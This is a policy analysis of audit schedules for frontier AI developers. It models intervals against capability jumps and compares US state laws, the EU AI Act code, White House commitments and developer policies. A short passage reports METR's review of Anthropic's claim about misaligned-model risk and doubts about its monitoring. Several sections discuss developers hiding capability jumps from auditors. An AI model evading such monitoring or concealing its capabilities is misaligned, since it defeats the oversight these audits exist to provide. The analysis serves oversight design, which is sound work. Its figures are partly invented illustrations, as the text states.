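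Benchmarks tend to overstate how well AI does everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on real tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November update useful.

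This gap is less reassuring for hacking than for office work, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Developers can therefore train the skill by reinforcement learning, and an attacker can try many times and keep the attempt that succeeds.

### Forecasts over three, six and twelve months

The table turns these figures into forecasts. The middle columns show how much METR's time horizon would grow at the older and the more recent doubling time. The last column shows how much progress would occur if a model seven months ahead of the trend appeared during the period. (These are calculations from the published rates, not published forecasts.)

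| Period | Horizon growth, doubling every 7 months | Horizon growth, doubling every 4 months | Progress with a seven-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 10 months' worth |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 13 months' worth |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 19 months' worth |

Average performance on checkable tasks is fairly predictable over three months. The two growth rates give forecasts that differ by only 25% over that period, much less than the possible error in the horizons. An ordinary three-month gain may be too small to measure reliably. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's Sonnet models gained 10 points from June 2024 to February 2025, or about four points every three months. Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro was seven points wide. Six-month forecasts are still useful as rough estimates. Over twelve months, the two forecasts differ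 by a factor of 2.4, and the choice of growth rate matters more than the measurement error.

Specific dangerous skills are harder to forecast, and forecasting over a shorter period helps less than one might expect. A jump equal to seven months of expected progress more than triples the gain expected over three months, but adds less than 60% to the gain expected over a year. Mythos Preview is a single case with a wide error range, so it shows that such jumps are possible but not how often to expect them. An auditor who uses a trend to set the next audit date would need to allow for such a jump even when the date is only a few months away.

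The date on which a model will cross a particular threshold is the hardest thing to predict. In August 2026, a careful review of public data gave little hint of what mathematicians would see by December. A forecaster may be able to say that models will probably reach a given level within a year, but the month can depend on a small gain in reliability or a new training method. A developer can forecast its own training compute a year ahead, because it has to arrange for chips and data centres, but compute is becoming less useful for predicting what the resulting model will do.

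Twelve-month forecasts also depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. In its October assessment, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If progress ran at twice the expected pace, the gains forecast for a year would arrive in six months.

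For forecasts a few months ahead, testing unreleased models is likely to work better than extrapolating from released ones. Someone with access to OpenAI's internal version of Astra could have tested its mathematical ability before the public saw the model. Nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained yet, so forecasts a year ahead still have to rely on extrapolation.

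## How unpredictable gains change the audit schedule

There seems to be no published formula for the best interval between audits when AI progress is uncertain. The closest work, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), models how long evaluators take to notice that AI has crossed a dangerous threshold. In one example, danger rises by one point per time step from 0 to 10, and the threshold is at 5. Good tests reveal the crossing after half a time step on average. Tests with a quarter of the detection rate take three times as long, and they miss the crossing altogether in just under 10% of cases. If evaluators also lack the money to test for more severe dangers, so that the detection rate collapses soon after the threshold, the weaker tests miss the crossing 40% of the time.

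The evaluators in this model test at every step, so it doesn't show how long they could safely wait between tests. But Bova and colleagues warn that evaluators who rely heavily on past trends will be slow to notice when danger starts rising faster, and that infrequent testing can lead to sudden surprises.

The reliability problem behind Diamond's game is a better starting point. As Rothenstein and Zamir recount, choosing inspection dates is an ordinary cost calculation if engineers know how likely a machine is to fail at each age, and Derman worked on the case where they don't. A capability jump is more like a machine failure than a move by Diamond's opponent, because the developer doesn't choose when the jump happens, although it can choose what to do after noticing it.

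The rules and figures below adapt this approach to AI. They are new calculations, not published results, and any input without a named source is invented.

### The longest safe interval

The safety margin, M, is how far capabilities can advance after an audit before the approved safeguards stop being adequate, measured in months of progress at the recent trend. Suppose the auditor judges that a developer's safeguards would still be adequate for models 12 months ahead of today's (M = 12), and that the developer needs two months from the start of the next audit to put stronger ones in place (the response lag, a). Progress continues during those two months, so the next audit has to start within ten months.

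If a jump worth J months of progress might also happen before the new safeguards are ready, the longest safe interval is

T = M − a − J.

A jump like Mythos Preview's, which was about seven months ahead of the trend, cuts the interval from ten months to three. The table also covers the case where progress is twice as fast as expected, so the developer uses up its margin in half the time.

| Size of the jump | Longest interval, expected pace | Longest interval, twice the pace |
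|---|---|---|
| No jump | 10 months | 4 months |
| 3 months of progress | 7 months | 2.5 months |
| 7 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| 10 months or more | none | none |

Epoch AI's confidence interval for the Mythos Preview jump ran from 3 to 13 months. At the low end, an audit every seven months would be enough, while at the high end no audit schedule would be frequent enough. The evidence on this one jump is therefore too weak to show whether periodic audits can keep a developer within its margin.

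Developers themselves plan for the possibility that the pace of AI progress doubles. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts such a doubling as a capability threshold if automated AI research is a plausible cause, and warns that other threats could then develop very quickly.

When J reaches M − a, even an audit that started immediately after the jump would leave no time to spare, so the audit has to happen before the developer uses the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) described such a procedure, in which developers would test weaker models first, try to forecast the planned model's results, and repeat the tests at regular intervals during training. In a mature system, a risky training run might also need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. When the audit comes before use, the response lag delays the product but no longer exposes anyone to an inadequately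 protected model.

The rule is very sensitive to M, which the auditor sets by judgment. Suppose an auditor planning for a seven-month jump believes the margin is 12 months when it is really nine. The auditor will allow three months between audits when the correct interval is zero.

One way to reduce this risk is to tie an audit's validity to conditions as well as a date. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the model. The auditor would suspend or downgrade the certificate if any of these changed materially. Aviation and information security already use versions of this approach. But there is no consensus in AI on how large a capability gain should count as material.

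*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of evaluating every three months or when performance increases sixfold, whichever comes first. The review scores this policy 90% for evaluation frequency, with the caveat that the meaning of "performance" is unclear. If it means METR's time horizon, doubling every four months, a sixfold increase is a little over ten months of progress. The trend supplies three of those months before the next scheduled evaluation, so only a jump equal to more than seven months of progress would bring the evaluation forward. A jump the size of Mythos Preview's would be slightly too small.

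A larger margin can be worth paying for because it allows less frequent audits. If each audit costs $5 million, auditing every three months costs $20 million a year. Safeguards that remain adequate for one more month of progress would extend the interval to four months and save $5 million a year. If the schedule didn't have to allow for a jump in capabilities, the same improvement would extend the interval from 10 months to 11 and save only about $500,000 a year.

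### The cheapest interval

The safety-margin rule prevents capabilities from getting ahead of safeguards for any length of time, whatever the cost. A regulator may instead want to weigh the cost of audits against the harm from unnoticed jumps in capability.

Suppose jumps arrive at random at a rate of λ per month, and each one costs society L for every month it goes unnoticed. An audit costs c and reveals every jump so far. If audits come every T months, a jump waits T/2 months on average, so the total cost per month is

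c/T + λLT/2.

A longer interval reduces the cost of audits and increases the harm. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/(λL)).

With c = $5 million, L = $100 million and one jump a year, the best interval is 1.1 months. At that interval, audits and harm cost about $110 million a year in total, compared with $170 million for quarterly audits and $605 million for annual ones.

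Nobody knows L, the monthly cost of an unnoticed jump, and plausible values differ enormously. If L is $1 million, the best interval between audits is 11 months, and if it is $10 billion, the best interval is about three days. An annual audit is the cheapest choice only if L is about $830,000. Anyone who defends annual audits on cost is therefore assuming that unnoticed jumps either do little harm or are very rare.

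Because the best interval depends on the square root of L, moderate errors in estimating L add little to total costs. An auditor who misjudges L by a factor of four chooses an interval that is wrong by a factor of two, which raises total costs to 25% above the minimum. An error by a factor of 100 raises them to five times the minimum.

Cheaper audits help less than the formula implies. The midpoint of Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate for a light audit is roughly $450,000, which would give an interval of ten days. But such an audit takes at least a few weeks, so the next would have to start before the last had finished. Light audits also miss more capability jumps. If each audit had an independent 50% chance of revealing a jump, the best interval at $5 million per audit would fall from 1.1 months to 19 days, because many jumps would go undetected until a second or third audit.

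The response lag doesn't affect the best interval, because it adds the same delay after every audit. But it can cost more than all the other costs combined. If the lag is two months, one jump a year causes $200 million of harm between its discovery and the repair. Cutting the lag to one month would save $100 million a year, almost as much as the best schedule costs in total. A developer could cut the lag by preparing stronger safeguards before it needs them.

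### Uncertainty about how often and how fast

In this model, uncertainty about λ is not by itself a reason to audit more often. If λ is equally likely to be half a jump a year or one and a half, the expected number of jumps is still one a year. Each jump adds its own harm in proportion to the delay, so the expected harm for any audit interval is the same as before, and 1.1 months is still the best interval.

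The result depends on harm growing linearly with time. But a jump may become more harmful the longer it goes unnoticed, for instance because more people learn to misuse the new ability or the developer builds further models on it. If the monthly loss starts at L and grows at a continuous rate g, a jump that goes unnoticed for s months causes a total loss of L(e^(gs) − 1)/g.

This matters most when audits are far apart, so the table uses L = $1 million, which gives an 11-month interval if the loss doesn't grow. It compares four beliefs about g, the last three of which have the same average.

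| Belief about the growth of the monthly loss | Best interval |
|---|---|
| No growth | 11 months |
| 20% a month for certain | 6.8 months |
| 0% or 40% a month, equally likely | 6.0 months |
| 10% a month with 90% probability, 110% with 10% probability | 4.5 months |

Faster growth than expected adds more harm than equally slower growth prevents. If the monthly loss grows at a continuously compounded rate of 20% a month, it reaches 3.3 times its starting level after six months. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 0% or 40%, the loss either stays the same or grows to 11 times its starting level, for an average of six times.

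Growth in the loss matters more here than uncertainty about that growth, unless there is some chance of extreme growth. A growth rate of 110% means the loss triples every month, and even a 10% chance of this shortens the interval by a third. Growth has little effect when audits are already frequent. With L = $100 million, for example, growth of 20% a month shortens the best interval from 33 days to 31.

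### Learning from quiet periods

An auditor could start with a guess about λ and revise it with experience. Statisticians often describe such a guess with a gamma distribution, which treats it as equivalent to having already seen a certain number of jumps over a certain time. Here the starting guess is worth one jump in 12 months (a shape of 1 and a rate of 12 months). After n jumps in t further months, the estimate becomes

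(1 + n)/(12 + t) jumps per month.

If a year passes without a jump, the estimated rate halves to one jump in 24 months, and the best audit interval lengthens from 1.1 months to 1.5. If there is one jump during the year, neither changes.

The more firmly an auditor held its original guess, the less it should lengthen the interval between audits after a quiet year. If the guess carried as much weight as observing four jumps in 48 months, its average would be the same, but a quiet year would lengthen the interval only to 1.2 months. A quiet year is also weaker evidence if audits can miss jumps. If they caught only half of all jumps, the first auditor's estimate would fall by a third instead of a half.

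The formula also assumes that λ never changes, which makes it dangerous to use for AI. Suppose that after the quiet year, jumps start arriving four times a year. The best interval would then be 17 days. An auditor who had lengthened the interval to 1.5 months would incur costs 59% above the minimum, compared with 25% for one who ignored the quiet year and stayed at 1.1 months.

New evidence corrects the estimate slowly. After four jumps in the second year, the auditor still estimates only 1.7 jumps a year. If the calm had lasted five years instead of one, the estimate after those four jumps would be 0.7. A long record of safety can therefore make an auditor slower to recognise that conditions have changed.

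Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, avoid this problem by letting the level of risk change unobserved. In their model, the world switches at random between a high-risk and a low-risk state, and a monitor learns about the current state only by looking. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose each state lasts a year on average. If no news arrives in the meantime, an auditor who is certain today that risk is low should see a 20% chance that it will be high in three months and a 32% chance in six months. Old evidence loses its value faster when the state switches more often.

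The paper then compares three monitoring policies. The first ignores the data. The second is short-sighted and monitors only when the current risk seems high enough to justify the cost. In the long run, it does no better than the first, because it stops monitoring as soon as the cost seems unjustified and so never benefits from knowing that risk is low. The third and best policy also counts the value of the information gained, so when prediction is neither too easy nor hopeless, it reduces monitoring after a quiet period but doesn't end it. Reports from whistleblowers or victims can make even the short-sighted policy useful, since they provide information when nobody is monitoring.

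In the model, the advantage in deterrence depends on potential violators not seeing what the monitor has found in the past. If they can see it, they adjust their behaviour to the monitor's beliefs, and all three policies perform equally badly. Frontier developers probably don't meet this condition, because they know the results of their own audits and can guess when the auditor has started to relax. Che and colleagues' case for continued monitoring is therefore stronger for dangers that nobody intends than for deliberate violations.

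A simple precaution is to ignore old evidence. If the auditor in the example counted only the last 12 months, the interval between its audits could never exceed 1.5 months, however long it went without seeing a jump. It would also react faster to a change, estimating 2.5 jumps a year after a year with four jumps. But it would audit too often if the world really had become safer.

### Which kind of schedule suits which kind of change

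An auditor can follow the calendar, wait for specified events, choose dates at random or monitor continuously. The table compares these schedules, assuming four perfect audits a year for the first three. It gives the average time before an auditor examines a capability jump, unless otherwise noted.

| How capabilities change | Calendar | Event triggers | Random dates | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
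| Smooth growth | No gap above 3 months | Small steps may trigger nothing | 37% of gaps above 3 months | Follows whatever it measures |
| Jumps at known events | 1.5 months | Audit before use | 3 months | Days, if a test exists |
| Jumps at unknown times | 1.5 months | 1.5 months, or more if events bunch | 3 months | Days, if a test exists |
| Jumps the developer hides | Up to 3 months | Until auditors learn of the event | 3 months, or 1.8 if audits are secret | Until auditors find the gap in coverage |

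Audits at fixed intervals work well when capabilities grow smoothly, because the auditor can calculate when the margin will run out. Audits triggered by events can miss smooth growth. Suppose a rule requires an audit only when a new model is at least four months of progress ahead of its predecessor. A developer could release four models in a row, each three months ahead of the last, and use up a 12-month margin without an audit. Measuring progress since the last audit, instead of since the last model, solves this problem.

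When jumps come with known events, such as the end of a large training run, an audit between the event and the model's first use can prevent any exposure. Whether this is worth the money depends on how many events there are and how many of the jumps they account for. In the example with L = $100 million, calendar audits alone cost society $110 million a year. If three quarters of jumps come with one of six events a year, and the developer waits for a $5 million audit each time, those audits cost $30 million. Calendar audits every 2.2 months for the remaining jumps cost $55 million, including the harm, for a total of $85 million. If only half the jumps come with these events, the total is $107 million, and event-triggered audits save almost nothing. With 11 or more events a year, they aren't worth the money even if the events account for three quarters of the jumps. A developer that releases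 models every few weeks would need lighter reviews for most of them, or triggers that select the important ones.

Some capability jumps aren't tied to an obvious event that could trigger an audit. A user may discover a better way to prompt an old model, or an engineer may connect it to a new tool. Evenly spaced calendar audits catch these accidental jumps soonest on average, while random dates double the average wait. Audits triggered by events can be even slower if the events bunch together. If four events are separated by gaps of one, one, one and nine months, a jump goes undetected for 3.5 months on average.

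Auditors can also carry out an unscheduled review when such a jump is discovered. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends this flexibility and estimates that a rapid review can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. That is fast for an audit, but it would take up most of the two-month response lag before the developer had fixed anything.

The hardest case is a jump that the developer notices first. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models this imbalance: the developer learns about a technology's harms as it progresses, and the regulator doesn't. The paper addresses how to make the developer stop or continue at the right point, not when to audit, but the difficulty is the same. A developer that has noticed a jump can keep quiet and start using it just after an audit. The harm then lasts for the whole interval instead of half of it, which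 shortens the best interval in the cost formula from 1.1 months to 23 days.

Randomising audit dates doesn't shorten this delay if the developer can see the audits. Diamond's secret dates would cut it to 1.8 months, and they don't require forecasting when capabilities will jump. Offering favourable terms for self-reporting would give the developer a reason to do so.

Event triggers don't work if the auditor depends on the developer to announce the event. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that to detect events themselves, auditors would need alerts about upcoming releases and approvals, and would need to see development plans, software repositories and how the company divides computing power among its research projects. A sudden transfer of computing power to one team might then prompt an audit even if the developer reported nothing.

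Continuous monitoring appears best in theory. If it cost $5 million a year and caught three quarters of jumps immediately, the total cost in the running example would fall to $60 million, again with a calendar audit every 2.2 months for the rest. Monitoring would still be worthwhile if it caught only a quarter of jumps, provided the auditor knew this and kept the interval between audits short. But if the auditor believed it caught three quarters and lengthened the interval accordingly, the total would be about $115 million, more than without any monitoring.

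That mistake is easy to make because monitoring software alerts only on what it measures. A model can gain an ability that no test covers, as in Bova and colleagues' example, where testing stops just beyond the threshold. The technology is also immature. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that audits with continuous monitoring and full access to a company's activities were at best very difficult. They thought such audits might become possible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon, and might be able to withstand determined deception late that year.

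### Too few auditors

The cheapest interval is of little use without enough auditors. Suppose a rapid review takes seven weeks and a team can do one at a time. Quarterly reviews of four developers would take 112 team-weeks a year, which requires three teams. Reviews every 1.1 months would require six teams, and each developer would always have at least one review in progress. One team could do about seven reviews a year, or fewer than two per developer, which is too few to cover a seven-month jump under the safety-margin rule.

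A shortage of audit teams affects event-triggered audits more than calendar audits, because a regulator can spread calendar audits over the year. If four developers finished new models in the same week and shared one audit team, the last would wait 21 weeks for its review to start. If a rule prohibited using a model before its review, the regulator would face heavy pressure to grant exceptions. Without such a rule, the last developer could use its model for five months before anyone examined it. Event-triggered audits may therefore require paying for spare teams that are idle for part of the year.

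The cost formula also gives the value of training more auditors. If the developer in the running example has four audits a year, a fifth would benefit society by $30 million and cost $5 million. If it has 11, a twelfth would prevent only about as much harm as it costs.

If the total number of audits can't increase, the regulator can minimize expected harm by giving each developer audits in proportion to the square root of λL, the harm its unnoticed jumps would cause. A developer with four times the expected harm of the others should therefore get twice as many audits. If one such developer and three ordinary ones share 12 audits, the first should get about five and the others between two and three each. This reduces total harm by only 11% compared with three audits each. Since outsiders can barely estimate λ or L for a single developer, giving each developer the same number of audits adds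 little expected harm unless the differences in risk are very large.

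## How often AI developers are audited under current laws, pledges and proposals

Only one of the main laws on frontier AI requires regular outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

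California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* rely on documents that developers write about themselves. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate a model when it has grounds to do so. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Commission's voluntary code of practice sets out one way for developers to comply with the Act's rules for the most advanced models.

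| | Who is covered | Regular duties | Event triggers | Who checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Outside audit every year from 2028; summaries of risks from internal use every three months | Risk summary with each new or substantially modified model; incident report within 72 hours | An auditor the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
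| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as Illinois | Framework review every year; internal-use summaries every three months | Same as Illinois | The developer, which reports to a state office | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Same as Illinois | Same as New York | Risk summary with each new or substantially modified model; incident report within 15 days | The developer, which reports to a state office | $1 million per violation |
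| EU AI Act and code | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, presumed to be those above 10^25 operations | Under the code, an updated risk assessment at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Full assessment before a model goes on the market; lighter tests at chosen points; Commission evaluation on specified grounds | The provider, outside evaluators, and the Commission or its experts | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

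Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the EU fine is the higher of the two amounts. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, it could reach $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the $1 million maximum in Illinois for a first violation. Illinois applies the same maximum to a developer that skips its audit. Since even a light audit can cost about $600,000, a deep one could easily cost more than the fine for skipping it.

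### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are developers' published accounts of how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and explain any material deviation from the rules.

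The developer writes its own framework, so the auditor can confirm that the developer kept its promises without judging whether they were good enough. The developer may also weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Even so, there is a good case for yearly audits. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a light audit would cost about a tenth of one per cent of revenue. A yearly schedule gives the young AI auditing profession time to grow, and it suits governance and safety culture because they change slowly. The audit should also make false claims riskier, since the law prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance and gives the auditor access to the unredacted documents.

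The main objection is that a year between audits is too long. In the summer of 2026, two successive Claude Opus models were each the newest in their line for only about two months. The wording of the law also allows gaps longer than a year. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If "annually" means once in each calendar year, a developer could hire an auditor in January 2028 and the next one in December 2029, 23 months later.

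The computing threshold may also exclude important models. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, so they fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. The law covers Anthropic if it trains even one model above the threshold, but the company's framework, and therefore the audit, need only cover models above it.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and could cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years, although they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 providers.

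### States that rely on reports

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opposition concerns and also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). New York later reduced its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

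*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach in SB 53. Policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Under SB 53, developers choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, which gives legislators something to base later rules on. But the report also concludes that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation, because the state otherwise has few ways to check whether disclosures are accurate.

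The most frequent duty in all three states is to send a confidential summary of risks from internal use every three months. This covers the models that worry evaluators most, but a developer may propose a different reasonable schedule, and in California that schedule doesn't need the state's agreement. The summary covers "any assessment" of these risks, so a developer that made no assessment that quarter may have nothing to send.

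The Illinois General Assembly's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have required developers to publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days and have an outside audit every calendar year. SB 315 also includes a yearly audit, but its quarterly summaries stay confidential, so outsiders can't compare one quarter with the next.

### Evaluations in the European Union

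The EU code comes closest to a schedule that follows changes in capability. Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they define in advance, which may depend on time, training compute, stage of development or new tools. If the results are worrying, they must investigate further.

Providers must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing models. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. No American state law in the table requires a comparable forecast. An auditor could use these forecasts to set the next audit date, and could later check their accuracy to judge how much to trust the developer's next forecast.

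The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a provider can do without them if its model is comparably safe to one that has already proved acceptable, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Under the second exception, a shortage of evaluators leads to fewer outside evaluations, and the provider doesn't have to delay the release.

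The European Commission's own evaluations have no fixed interval. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model to judge compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate large-scale risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request every level of access that the provider's employees have, including access to model weights. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Being kept off the market could cost a successful developer more than a fine.

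This approach lets the Commission concentrate on the most worrying models, but a developer may go for years without an evaluation if nothing alerts the Commission. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the Commission's power over models used only internally is doubtful.

### The White House commitments

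The first new outside audits in the United States may come from a voluntary accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026. In it, AI companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to dates, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

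By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they could use to judge the controls.

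The auditors don't have to finish by any set date, and the published deadlines don't include a second audit. A company could keep the December promise by signing a contract and still not receive its first audit report until 2028.

The accord is still useful because it could have auditors working at six companies one year before the Illinois duty begins. It also includes Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, and gives each company's board a role in responding to bad findings.

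Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could fulfil the same promise with very different audits. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound. It also applies to the frequency of audits, because a promise of quarterly audits means little if the company can choose how narrow each one is.

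A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. Thirty days is enough time to test a model, but a rapid review of a company's controls can take six to eight weeks.

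### Intervals in developers' own policies

Developers' own policies often set shorter intervals than the laws do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adopted in February 2026 commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. The two reports METR reviewed, one from February and one on the models of 15 July, fit that schedule.

Other policies have tied the timing of evaluations to changes in the models. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tied evaluations more to events, such as the planned release of a frontier model, a significant change in how people can use an existing one, or an update with an unexpectedly large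 gain in capability.

Developers know their own plans, so they can choose triggers that fit their work and change them quickly when a test becomes obsolete. But most of these intervals apply to checks that developers carry out themselves, and developers can lengthen the intervals whenever they become inconvenient.

In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises an evaluation every three months, missing one is a violation. The risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less, or to describe the triggers for an evaluation so loosely that nobody could prove a breach.

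### Assurance levels and METR's October review

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to clarify how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. At higher levels, they get more access and rely less on unverified claims. The highest level is continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

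Such levels would let a customer or regulator tell a two-week review from a year of close examination. The levels would also address part of Desai's objection to the accord. But the upper levels are still only plans, and developers may treat the lowest one as a seal of approval.

METR's October 2026 review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes) shows that a light review can provide only limited confidence. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

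A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities becomes less reliable with every new model. METR published its review on 20 October, about three months after the date it covers, and Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in between. Those releases weakened the main reason for the review's conclusion, though they don't prove that the conclusion was out of date by the time it was published.

The review also shows why access to nonpublic information matters. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The Illinois law will let auditors see unredacted documents, but the report released to the public will be redacted.

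If an Illinois audit took as long as METR's review and the developer used its full 30 days to publish, the findings would appear about four months after the date they describe. With yearly audits, those findings would be about 16 months old when the next ones appeared. A regulator could shorten the four-month delay by setting a deadline for each audit, which would cost much less than doubling the number of audits.

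### Internal auditors, embedded evaluators and a waiting period

Internal auditors already have access to the company's systems, so one team could review them rapidly every six to eight weeks and follow up quickly when a repair fails.

Internal auditors are the developer's employees, so outsiders have little reason to trust their conclusions. An outside auditor could make those conclusions more credible by repeating a sample of the internal auditors' checks. The Illinois law allows this, since it requires the yearly auditor to assess the developer's internal controls.

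In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would place external evaluators permanently inside frontier developers, require risk assessments and external testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period would allow time for an audit at the point where it could prevent the most harm. A model that helps build its successor may pass on its flaws, and researchers may find it hard to stop using a model they rely on. If a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, a 60-day wait leaves 4 to 18 days to fix any problems, and a 90-day wait leaves 34 to 48. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is too short for such a review.

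How often a developer would have to wait depends on what counts as "much stronger". Anthropic released its last three Opus models about 60 days apart. If each release had started a 90-day wait before the model could be used for research, the company would have finished the next model before the wait ended. If only exceptional models trigger the wait, a developer could avoid it by advancing in smaller steps, unless the law measures progress since the last reviewed model.

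David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading company behind it would be shaping rules that hold back its rivals. This is a reasonable worry about a law that could require permanent evaluators at small companies, though a revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would reduce it. Kaplan's warning about speed limits also applies to the proposal, since developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

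### The SAFE AI Act draft

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

These measures would address different weaknesses of periodic audits. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the developer for their next contract. Liability gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no auditor has thought of. A limit on capability growth could keep a model within its safety margin until the next audit, which an audit schedule alone can't guarantee.

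The limit would be hard to enforce, because regulators would need a measure of capability that developers couldn't easily manipulate. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If progress continued at the rates METR has measured, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow 6- to 23-fold in that period. Even if Congress passed the draft at the start of 2027, most of its measures would begin in mid-2028, several months after the audit duty in Illinois.

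The draft would not override stronger state laws, so a developer might face both federal evaluators and an Illinois audit. Illinois's emergency management agency can avoid this duplication by accepting compliance with a federal law instead, if that law requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

### Who can do the audits, and who pays

Even the current rules may require more auditors than are available. If 15 providers each needed two seven-week reviews a year, the reviews would take 210 team-weeks, the full working time of just over four teams. This illustrative calculation uses the upper end of the range that the chairs of the EU code assumed. Under the White House deadlines, six companies have to hire their auditors within the same few weeks.

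Governments also need their own experts. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but found them so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Such an office will struggle to notice when a model needs an unscheduled evaluation.

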